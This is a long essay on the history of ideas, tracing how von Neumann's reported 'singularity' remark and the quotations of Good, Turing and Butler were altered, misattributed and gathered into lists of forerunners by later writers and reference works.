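In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the remark, and he replaced the words between "progress of technology" and "gives the appearance" with an ellipsis. This cut "which", keeping the sentence grammatical, but it also cut "changes in the mode of human life", which was half of what the conversation was about. "Was quoted as saying" indicates that somebody else passed the words on, but it still presents them as von Neumann's exact words, which Ulam never claimed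 to give. The passage does not name Ulam, so a reader would have to look for him in the notes.

Rob Toews changed a verb when he included the quotation in a list of quotations about AI for *Forbes*. In his version, progress and changes in human life "give" the appearance of a singularity, which makes a complete sentence that von Neumann could have spoken. Toews dated it to 1958. Robert Elliott Smith pointed out in a 2020 blog post, *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, that von Neumann had died in 1957 and that Ulam wrote the words as a paraphrase in a posthumous tribute. Toews's date probably came from Ulam's article, which did appear in 1958 and whose date looks like that of the remark when Ulam's name is left out.

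Global Advisors (2026), a consultancy, wrote a new opening for the quotation and attributed the result to von Neumann. In the new opening, which is in square brackets, "the accelerating pace of technology" gives the appearance of a singularity. The brackets at least show readers that someone changed the wording.

Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* avoided the problem by using a verb that needs only a noun phrase after it. In a copy that the University of North Texas archived in January 2013, von Neumann "in the mid 1950s spoke of" accelerating progress and the rest of the quotation. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, so "mid 1950s" looks like a guess. The article's introduction also said that the term "was coined by" von Neumann. The article then credited Vinge with originally coining the longer term "technological singularity", and did not mention until the history section that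 von Neumann's words came from a conversation with Ulam.

### From "paraphrased" to "warned"

In *What is the Singularity?* (2001), the futurist John Smart was almost as careful as Vinge. He wrote that von Neumann "may have been the first to use the term", placed the idea in "casual conversation" among early computer scientists, and referred readers to Vinge's essay. He left out Ulam's sentence and Vinge's reservation, but readers could find both in that essay.

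Other writers dropped the "may". James Williams, in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a review for *Philosophy Now*, stated as fact that von Neumann "first applied" the word to the effects of technology. In a 2019 article on Condorcet, Prasad wrote that von Neumann was "quoted as claiming" the remark. "Claiming" implies that von Neumann was prepared to defend the idea, but Ulam had reported only what two people talked about.

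Socrates (2025) writes in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, a post on the Singularity Weblog, that von Neumann "warned of" the singularity. Nothing in Ulam's sentence shows that von Neumann was trying to alarm anybody. In 1955 he did warn readers of *Fortune* about a technological crisis, but in other words and for reasons he explained.

Later writers also implied that there were more witnesses than Ulam, who is the only one. Socrates attributed the account to von Neumann's "biographer and colleagues", and Global Advisors to "Biographers and colleagues". A reader would naturally assume that several people independently remembered von Neumann saying this.

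Wikipedia's editors moved in the other direction. By about 2024 they had replaced "coined" with a statement that von Neumann was the first to use the "concept" of a singularity in connection with technology. In March 2026 *Technological singularity* called him "the first person known to have discussed" one. That wording is close to the evidence, but if he was talking with Ulam, Ulam has an equal claim to have discussed it first and a better claim to have written it down.

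| Date | Writer | Words of attribution | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann | The thought is von Neumann's, and the wording may be Ulam's |
| 2001 | Smart | "may have been the first to use the term" | The word is perhaps von Neumann's |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | "was quoted as saying" | These are his exact words, passed on by someone else |
| 2013 | Wikipedia | "was coined by"; "spoke of" | He invented the term and said this himself |
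| 2019 | Prasad | "was quoted as claiming" | He held this as a thesis |
| By 2020 | *Forbes* list | Von Neumann, 1958 | He said or wrote it in 1958 |
| About 2024 | Wikipedia | First person to use the "concept" | The concept is his |
| 2025 | Socrates | "warned of" | He wanted people to worry |
| March 2026 | *Technological singularity* | "first person known to have discussed" | He talked about it |
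| June 2026 | Global Advisors | "later described" | He returned to the subject and defined it |

The versions do not get steadily worse. The most careful wording since Smart's is from 2026, and so is the least careful.

### Meanings that Ulam's sentence does not contain

Writers who introduce Ulam's phrase with the wrong verb give von Neumann too much credit for it, but readers can still judge the phrase itself. Some later writers also explained what von Neumann meant, and their explanations misled readers more.

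Kurzweil found "two important observations" in Ulam's sentence: that human progress is exponential, and that exponential growth starts slowly and turns explosive after the "knee of the curve". The sentence contains neither idea. "Ever accelerating" fits many curves besides an exponential, and an exponential has no singularity. Kurzweil knew this, since he wrote on the previous page that the growth rates he expected "will still be finite" from a strictly mathematical point of view. He was free to use "singularity" loosely for his own theory, but he attributed that loose meaning to von Neumann, whose reported phrase has a strict one.

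*Technological singularity* reports that the physicist Theodore Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both objected that exponential curves do not have a knee. The point where such a curve seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. If something doubles every year, the curve on a ten-year chart seems to take off in about year 8. On a twenty-year chart, it seems to take off in about year 18, and the first decade looks flat because the value in year 10 is only about a thousandth of the final height.

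Wikipedia's editors went further and gave von Neumann a theory of thinking machines. The article had long contained a sentence about how leading writers define the singularity, and the names in it changed:

- In January 2013 the writers were Vinge and Kurzweil.
- By about 2024 they were von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil, who "define the concept in terms of the technological creation of super intelligence".
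- By March 2026 they were Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

The middle version is wrong about von Neumann, because the only remark linking him to the term does not define it or mention intelligence. The editors cited two sources for the sentence, including Vinge's 1993 essay, in which he wrote almost the opposite. Elsewhere the article correctly reported Vinge's view that change without superintelligence would not be a true singularity. The editors applied this standard to people who use the word for other technologies, such as molecular manufacturing, but not to von Neumann.

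Replacing von Neumann with Good was a clear improvement, since Good did write about superintelligent machines. But Good did not use the word "singularity" in this sense either, so he cannot have defined it.

The blogs added a definition of their own. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012, last revised in July 2024), a list on the Singularity Weblog, gave von Neumann's "alleged definition" of the singularity as the moment beyond which "technological progress will become incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". The word "alleged" suggests that Danaylov had some doubts. In 2025 the same blog called it "Von Neumann's own working definition" and added that it "was clear". A year later, Global Advisors wrote that von Neumann "later described" the singularity in this way, as if he had returned to the subject. None of the three accounts named a document or a witness.

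The definition may have started as somebody's explanation of Ulam's sentence. In his notes for a 2005 talk, Vinge listed Ulam's tribute under an idea very similar to the definition, that progress might become too complex and rapid to comprehend.

Another of the blog's explanations was certainly misattributed to von Neumann. After quoting Ulam, the blogger Socrates wrote "In other words" and described a moment when human life would be "fundamentally and irreversibly altered". Less than a year later, Global Advisors put the phrase in quotation marks and presented it as part of von Neumann's working definition.

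With these additions, the remark does much better on the four-part test, because Wikipedia's editors supplied the superhuman machine that the first part requires. This is retrofitting, though probably unintentional. People who know what "singularity" means today tend to explain older uses of the word by that meaning, and later writers may copy the explanation along with the quotation.

### Turing and Good cut short

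Writers can also change a quotation by leaving part of it out. The 2013 version of Wikipedia's article quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking has started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The quotation then has an ellipsis and resumes with the machines taking control, as in *Erewhon*.

The quotation starts partway through a sentence, leaving out Turing's statement that this outcome was only probable and his joke about the intellectuals who would be busy trying to keep up. The dots replace his remark that the machines would not die and could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. Readers who disagree about whether Turing was being ironic need the missing lines. Cutting the remark also weakens his argument that we should "therefore" expect the machines to take control. He gave three reasons, that the machines are quick, do not die and keep learning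 from each other, and the shortened quotation keeps only the first.

The missing remark is also the closest this passage comes to describing machines improving machines, so an editor looking for early versions of the intelligence explosion had more reason to keep it than to cut it.

Wikipedia's article similarly shortened the 1847 joke from the *Primitive Expounder*. Its quotation begins with an ellipsis, omits the school-journal editor who had worried about calculating machines, and attributes both the worry and the joke to R. Thornton, the *Expounder*'s editor. This makes the joke look like the climax of Thornton's own alarm.

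Danaylov's list and Wikipedia make exactly the same cuts in both passages. Either he or Wikipedia's editors copied the other, or both used the same earlier text, so the two are not independent evidence of what Turing said or what the *Expounder* printed.

By March 2026 the editors had replaced the Turing quotation in the article's history section with a paragraph on his 1950 paper. They credited him with arguing there that a machine could behave as intelligently as a person. They did not mention the paper's passages on self-modifying programs and on minds that reach a critical mass, which are much closer to Good's idea.

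Danaylov and the 2013 Wikipedia article both cut the condition about keeping the machine under control from Good's sentence about the last invention. They ended the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make" and replaced Good's comma with a full stop. This cut is worse than the one in the Turing passage, where a careful reader can see from the dots that something is missing, because Good's shortened sentence looks complete.

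Anyone who knew only the short version could reasonably think Good had not considered the problem of control, although he raised it in the same sentence.

In fairness to the people who cut the condition, Good himself left it out of a later sentence, which Vinge's essay also quotes. In it, Good writes that an ultraintelligent machine will probably be built in the twentieth century and "will be the last invention that man need make". He presumably expected readers to remember the condition.

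Vinge kept the condition when he quoted Good's paragraph, but he joined it to the later sentence with an ellipsis, omitting Good's remark that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. The omission affects the history Vinge went on to tell. He wrote that recognition spread "through the sixties and seventies and eighties" and that science-fiction writers perhaps felt its impact first. This puts them after Good, although Good had said in the omitted remark that science fiction made the point before he did.

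Wikipedia's editors also added to Good's idea. In the 2013 version, Good suggests that machines that "even slightly surpass human intellect" could improve their own designs. The first improvements might be small, but a more intelligent machine would be better at making itself more intelligent. In the 2026 version, the editors describe Good's "model" as one in which "more intelligent generations would appear more and more rapidly". In 1965, Good began with a machine that can "far surpass" every human intellectual activity, as the article's own quotation from him shows, and he did not describe a series of small steps that speed up.

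Good's paragraph is weakest on the third part of the four-part test, that each round comes faster than the last. The editors attributed this acceleration to Good anyway, much as they had attributed superhuman machines to von Neumann, whose remark did not mention them.

### Corrections

Several people have corrected some of these errors. Smith restored Ulam's role while explaining why he thought superintelligence was a myth, so he had no reason to protect von Neumann's reputation as a prophet. He still accepted that the remark was the first to use "singularity" in a way that people now associate with AI, which is a fair description.

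By 2026 Wikipedia's editors had named Ulam as the person who reported the conversation, stopped saying that von Neumann coined the term, removed von Neumann from the sentence about superintelligence, and restored the condition in Good's statement. Most of these changes made the article less dramatic.

They also introduced a new mistake in the history section of the March 2026 version, which quotes Ulam as writing "the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life". He wrote "ever accelerating" and "changes in the mode of human life", and the quotation has no ellipses to mark the missing words. The same article quotes him correctly further down, under the heading "Accelerating change".

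Corrections do not always help the writers who find them. The Global Advisors page lists Smith's post first among its references and cites it, together with the 2025 blog, for the statement that "Biographers and colleagues" had reported von Neumann's warning, but it does not mention Ulam.

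## How the list of forerunners was assembled and used

Various writers assembled the list of forerunners from 1993 on, adding one or two names at a time. Some of these writers were not interested in an intelligence explosion. Vinge's essay supplied von Neumann and Good, and many later readers learned of Butler through a book that made a different argument.

### Who added which names

That book was George Dyson's *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), which traces ideas about machine intelligence from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes to the 1990s. The philosopher Peter Suber called it "an argument disguised as an intellectual history" (Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*). Dyson argued that all intelligence is collective, as a mind emerges from neurons that are not intelligent, and that a global intelligence is now emerging from the links among people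 and machines.

Dyson therefore wanted thinkers who had compared machines with organisms or societies. Histories of computing often include some of them, such as Leibniz and Babbage. Others, such as Hobbes, Butler and H. G. Wells, were famous for other things, and a few, such as Barricelli, were nearly forgotten. Dyson expected people and machines to evolve together as partners, so his argument did not require machines to surpass their makers. In *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, a text for the website Edge, he wrote that Butler "faced the same mysteries" as today's researchers, which credits Butler with asking the right questions rather than making a correct forecast.

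Reviewers and readers drew on Dyson's account of Butler, often for a different purpose than Dyson's. Salon (1997) presented Butler as the man who had "staked out the territory" for people alarmed by machines. Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, admitted on his blog Rough Type that he had long known Butler's 1863 letter mainly through Dyson's quotations. He then found the whole letter online and reprinted it, including its jokes.

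John Smart's "brief history" of 2001 was an introduction for newcomers, with links and mailing lists at the end. Smart estimated that only "a few tens of thousands" of people had come across the idea. He started with the computer scientists of the Second World War, which he called a dramatic "if not entirely accurate" place to begin, and promised a longer history later. His theme was accelerating change, so after Turing and von Neumann he listed the physicist Richard Feynman, for a 1959 talk on miniaturisation, and Gordon Moore, for his forecast about computer chips. He also wrote that informal discussions among the early computer scientists "eventually led to" the work of Feynman and Good. Smart gave no evidence for either link, though the one to Good is plausible.

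In 2005 Kurzweil put von Neumann's supposed words into the first chapter of a popular book. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), about the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. He included Condorcet for his hope that medicine would lengthen life, not for anything about intelligence. He cited Turing for the test of machine thinking but did not mention the machines taking control. He was careful about von Neumann, quoting Ulam's sentence in full and saying only that von Neumann "seems to have alluded to" a singularity. He credited Good with the first clear statement of the narrower idea about self-improving machines.

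The philosopher David Chalmers wrote *The Singularity* (2010) to bring the subject to academic philosophers. He built his case on Good's paragraph and put Campbell's story and Ulam's sentence in footnotes. He and Bostrom both quoted Good without the condition about keeping the machine under control, although they discussed the dangers at length.

Muehlhauser compiled his 2012 timeline for yet another purpose, to collect early arguments about risk. He filed Butler's letter under machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence and noted that it recommended giving up machines. Steinhart made the strongest claim for Adams, and Prasad, in 2019, made the strongest claim for Condorcet. By 2025 the names had spread well beyond specialists, and the popular science site IFLScience had run a feature on Butler's letter.

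| Date | Writer | Some of the names | What the list was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Von Neumann, Good | To argue that superhuman intelligence is coming |
| 1997 | Dyson | Hobbes, Butler, Barricelli | To argue that intelligence is collective |
| 2001 | Smart | Turing, von Neumann, Feynman, Good, Moore | To introduce newcomers to accelerating change |
| 2005 | Bostrom | Condorcet, Turing, von Neumann, Good | To trace the roots of transhumanism |
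| 2010 | Chalmers | Good, with Campbell and von Neumann in footnotes | To set out an argument for philosophers |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser | Butler, von Neumann, Turing, Good | To collect early arguments about risk |

The lists overlap less than a reader might expect. Nearly all of them include Good and von Neumann. Smart left out Condorcet, Butler, Adams and Campbell, and Bostrom's references don't include Butler, Adams or Campbell. Most short versions no longer include Feynman or Moore. Reference works often name only the latest figures. For example, an entry on the website Critical Posthumanism credits Good with the idea and Vinge with the word "singularity".

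Most lists leave out von Neumann's lectures on automata, which are hard to quote briefly, and Good's 1959 report. The compilers omitted them because they wanted short, striking sentences by famous people, which are not always the best evidence of what those people thought.

### A famous mathematician

Von Neumann's reputation makes him the most useful name on the list. In a 2025 post, the blogger Socrates described von Neumann's work on quantum mechanics, game theory, computers and nuclear weapons before quoting the singularity remark. Socrates then called the remark "sober forecasting from a man whose predictions had already shaped nuclear warfare", and von Neumann "the true origin point" of modern thinking about the singularity.

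Readers of the post are already impressed by von Neumann when they reach the quotation, but his work on game theory is not evidence that history is approaching a singularity. His record as a forecaster was also mixed. He feared a postwar calamity and thought free energy was possible, but neither came about.

It would still be reasonable to give von Neumann's opinion some weight. He understood computers better than almost anyone alive, and if he had studied the prospect of machines outgrowing people and concluded that it was real, a busy reader would have a good reason to look into it. But Ulam's sentence does not show that he reached that conclusion.

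The blog post does not show that the name persuaded anybody. Some evidence suggests that famous names made little difference to academics. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that philosophers and scientists had mostly ignored the subject, although Good was "an eminent academic", and he suggested that its speculative flavour had put them off. Vinge had already quoted von Neumann in his essay seventeen years earlier. The names may have persuaded general readers more, who made up most of the audience, but nobody seems to have measured this.

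### An ancient desire

A list of forerunners can also make a new and odd idea look old. Bostrom's history begins, "The human desire to acquire new capacities is as ancient as our species itself." It then runs from the Sumerian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero looks for a herb that gives immortality, through the alchemists and the Renaissance to Bacon, Newton and Kant. Bostrom concludes that transhumanism "has roots in rational humanism".

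This gave the movement much more distinguished origins than people usually attributed to it. Deprez (2021), in *A French History of Transhumanism*, observed that people tend to think of the movement as a product of Silicon Valley. A reader who held that view in 2005 would have learned from Bostrom that its concerns were those of the Enlightenment.

Bostrom was selective about forerunners. He considered Friedrich Nietzsche, whose "overman" sounds like an obvious one, but decided that the likeness was mostly superficial because Nietzsche meant personal growth in a few exceptional people, not technology. Bostrom thought that transhumanists had at least as much in common with the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. He also described a mystical line of thought running from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Frank Tipler, but said that it had not caught on. These judgements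 are sensible, though they also give the movement a more respectable ancestry.

The age of an idea is weak support for it, since astrology is also very old. Several of Bostrom's earliest examples, such as Prometheus and Daedalus, are stories about characters who suffer for overreaching, and a sceptic could use them to argue that the singularity is another myth.

Histories of this kind may have done more for people inside the movement than for outsiders. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, called Condorcet "our proto-transhumanist Enlightenment hero" in an essay on belief in progress. He was evidently writing for readers who already admired Condorcet. Such readers need no persuading, but a line of ancestors gives them a sense of identity and belonging. We can only guess whether Bostrom's pages won over anyone who had thought transhumanism disreputable.

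### Minds that seem to agree

When a French philosopher, an English satirist and two great mathematicians all appear to expect the same thing, the expectation seems less likely to be one person's fancy. The description of Dyson's book in the library catalogue WorldCat promises readers visionaries from Hobbes to von Neumann "who foresaw the development of artificial intelligence". Agreement of this sort is good evidence only if the people reached their views separately, and many of those on the list did not:

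- Turing had read *Erewhon* and cited it.
- Von Neumann built his theory of automata on Turing's universal machine.
- Good had worked with Turing, and said that science fiction had already made his point.
- Smart sent his readers to Vinge for von Neumann's use of the word, and Chalmers introduced Ulam's sentence with "As Vinge (1993) notes".

The last of these concerns the people who compiled the lists rather than the forerunners, but it matters just as much. A reader who finds von Neumann in five histories may think that five historians have checked him. If all five took him from Vinge, at most one person has checked. Condorcet's jury theorem has the same problem when voters all copy one newspaper, because their votes are no longer independent.

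People are also bad at knowing whether they thought of something themselves. Chalmers recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his paper, that he first thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s. The idea felt like his own, but he thought others had probably influenced him, since he had certainly come across *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. If Chalmers can't be sure about his own case after twenty years, historians should be slow to declare that Good or Campbell thought of the idea unaided.

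A few of the forerunners, such as Adams and von Foerster, seem to have worked independently. But they were writing about different things, so they did not agree with each other, or with Good, about what would happen. Chalmers found much the same in the older science fiction that one commentator had collected. Most of it was about minds greater than ours, and very little described machines designing smarter machines, which then did the same. He thought Campbell's story came closest.

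Even if these writers had reached the same idea independently, their agreement would mainly show that the idea comes easily to people who think about machines. For centuries, inventors who had never heard of each other designed perpetual-motion machines, which cannot work.

Only one reader's response to this use of a list is on record. Suber complained that Dyson had left his thesis too sketchy, but called himself someone "who was persuaded to take the idea seriously". He credited Dyson with enough evidence to make the thesis plausible, and much of that evidence was historical. However, the idea Suber took seriously was a collective intelligence made up of people and machines. He praised Dyson for ignoring the stand-alone thinking machine, the starting point of Good's argument. He also noted that Dyson's conclusions were "not closely tied" to the history in each chapter, so he had seen the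 gap between the forerunners and the thesis. Dyson had persuaded him to take an interest in the thesis but not to agree with it.

### Only a question of time

A list of early predictions can make the predicted outcome look inevitable. Danaylov (2025) wrote in *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* that in Butler's vision machines would "one day, inevitably" replace humanity, and that if Butler was right, the race between people and machines is "already here". Butler did call the machines' supremacy "simply a question of time" in his letter. But the people of *Erewhon* destroy their machines and go on living without them, so the outcome was not inevitable even in Butler's satire.

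Kurzweil relied much more on trends than on forerunners. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of him, describes his "law of accelerating returns" as an exponential trend that he offers as proof that the singularity must come. The essay does not discuss the forerunners at this point, but they can make such a trend more persuasive. Condorcet in 1795, Butler in 1863, Turing in 1951 and Good in 1965 look like points on a curve, as if each man saw the same event more clearly as it got nearer.

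The pattern comes largely from how people choose the names. Somebody who collects forerunners of the singularity has no reason to include people who expected it not to happen. Hartree was a computer pioneer too, but he told BBC listeners in 1951 that a computer only follows its instructions, and he does not appear in these lists. Short histories also seldom mention the predictions whose dates failed, such as Adams's that thought would reach its limit in 1921 and Good's of an intelligence explosion in 1978, though both would fit the curve poorly.

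Not every list of forerunners suggests that the singularity is inevitable. Muehlhauser collected warnings, so he presumably believed that people could still act on them. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, studies mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence since the 1960s. She finds three kinds of posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and argues that they involve different beliefs about who or what makes history happen. In all three, the passage to a posthuman world combines continuity with radical change. A long line of forerunners supplies the continuity, which may help to explain why forerunners appeal to people who expect a complete break with the past.

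Here too the effect on readers is an inference, though it would not be hard to test. An experimenter could show one group Good's paragraph alone and another group the same paragraph preceded by the famous names, then ask both how likely they think an intelligence explosion is. Until somebody does this, it is fair to say that these passages use the names to impress, but not that the names are why anyone believes in the singularity.

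### The critics' lists

People who distrust the idea also collect forerunners. The "original alarmist" in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener warned about thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and the article reproduces a newspaper cutting headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". It also shows part of a text on automation that refers to Butler's predictions, so Butler was part of this debate long before Dyson revived interest in him.

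Histories of the singularity often leave out Wiener, as Smart's does. He has a better claim than Butler to be a forerunner of worry about AI, because he was serious and worked on the machines himself. In a list of past alarms, the same facts count against people who worry about AI today, because he was already frightened seventy years ago and humans are still in charge.

The argument has some force, because if experts have often been wrong in predicting disaster from machines, we should want better evidence the next time. But it depends on what they predicted and for when. A warning about machines that did not yet exist was not wrong merely because they took a long time to arrive. Freethink also states that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced today's, which treats a similarity as evidence of influence, as admirers of von Neumann also do.

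Other critics put the singularity in a line of religious hopes, with superintelligence in place of God and uploading a mind to a computer in place of heaven. Scholars have studied these likenesses for some time, not necessarily to discredit anyone. Geraci and Robinson give a short history of this work in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. The symposium grew out of a conference at a research centre in Bedford, England, which had emerged from a religious community that expected the end of the world.

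Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, thinks there was a real break between religious and scientific accounts of the end of the world. In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), he argues that before the Enlightenment most thinkers could not conceive of a species disappearing for good, because they believed that the universe was morally ordered and that everything possible must exist. Geology then revealed past catastrophes, the study of populations made humanity look like one vulnerable species among others, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about distant dangers. If he is right, a preacher announcing the Last Judgement and a scientist estimating the risk of extinction are making different kinds of claim, even when they sound alike. Skinner made the same objection to claims that earlier writers anticipated later ideas, and here it gives defenders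 of the modern idea a reason not to count religious prophecies among its forerunners.

Moynihan's own choice of forerunners has been controversial. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books accused him of using euphemisms for the eugenics of the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose plans Moynihan had called the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Bostrom, whose history also includes Haldane, wrote that Haldane had hoped to make people "taller, healthier, and smarter" through genetics. Later in the article, Bostrom condemned the century's coercive eugenics programmes. A French book by Alexandre Moatti traces transhumanism to France between 1930 and 1980 and to prewar eugenic biology. Deprez, who reviewed the book, considers that lineage open to debate.

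Historians who take no side also disagree about where to start. In their study of transhumanist ideas of world order, Bell and Taillandier begin with the First World War, some 3,600 years after *Gilgamesh*, and treat Darwin and early genetics as the turning point. Starting with genetics instead of *Gilgamesh* puts eugenics, rather than a universal human wish, near the centre of the story.

Showing that an idea is related to embarrassing ones, or that a genius held it, does not settle whether it is true. Sceptics do better to dispute the mechanism, as Naam (2026) does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by arguing against recursive self-improvement itself. His argument does not depend on whether anyone mentioned recursive self-improvement before 2020.

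### The case for naming forerunners

Scholars are supposed to say who had an idea first. If Vinge had left out Good, he would have been taking credit for Good's argument, and readers would have had more reason to complain than they do now. Chalmers's footnote says that Ulam reported the word "singularity" in a related sense, and it names Vinge as the source. This is ordinary good practice, and it is hard to see it as an attempt to borrow von Neumann's prestige.

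Lists have also drawn attention to people who had been unfairly neglected. Dyson said that Barricelli's work had not received the recognition it deserved, and he tried to correct that. Suber knew of no other history of early thinking about machine intelligence as rich or surprising as Dyson's. Without such books, few people could check whether the forerunners meant what later writers say they meant. Carr helped in a small way by going from a quotation of Butler's letter to the full text and reprinting it.

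The most important point in the list's defence is that the argument does not need it. Chalmers set the argument out in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He attached two qualifications. "Soon" means within decades, though the first step may take centuries, and each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. None of the three premises mentions a forerunner, so proof that Ulam had invented the singularity remark, or that Butler had meant every word, would not make any of them more or less likely.

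Chalmers also separated two processes that Good had treated as one. In an intelligence explosion each machine designs a more intelligent one, while in a speed explosion each machine designs a faster one, and either could happen without the other. In an example that supplies the rates Good left out, designing the next machine takes two years of a machine's own working time, and each new machine is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and all the rounds together take four years. After ten rounds, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, and only a day and a half of the four years would be left. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop this growth before it became infinite.

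The objections are also about the premises. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that improvements that keep shrinking may never add up to more than a finite limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as at least a certain minimum size. That deals with the formal point, but a critic can still doubt that every machine will be able to take another step that large. Others questioned whether engineers could ever copy something as complicated as the brain. Readers who want to know whether to expect an intelligence explosion will find these disputes useful and don't need to read von Neumann.

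But if the forerunners make no difference to the argument, writers lose nothing by describing them accurately. A claim such as "the true origin point" still needs the same evidence as any other historical claim. Giving credit is a good reason to name Ulam, Butler or Adams, but writers should credit them only for what they said.

### Old texts and new machines

Recent developments in AI have made the old texts easier to admire. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks had also changed. Good described machines that do part of the work of building better machines, and their arrival makes it natural to look again at anyone who wrote about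 something similar.

People tend to return to Butler's letter when AI is in the news. Carr thought that "dire new predictions" about intelligent machines might have given it more resonance than ever. In 2025 Danaylov found it hard to believe that its words were not written in the age of neural networks. These reactions are understandable, and they reflect the readers' own time. People who know how events turned out usually overestimate how clearly others foresaw them.

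New machines can change how likely a prediction looks, but they cannot turn a joke into a prediction or show whether von Neumann or Ulam chose the word "singularity". Likewise, the fact that 13 November 2026 passed without a doomsday does not show that von Foerster was foolish in 1960, because he never believed the population would become infinite.

The 1847 joke in the *Primitive Expounder* may gain the most from hindsight. If AI systems come to redesign themselves without help, its line about machines that "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" will read like a plain description, even though its author was teasing a man who sold calculating machines.
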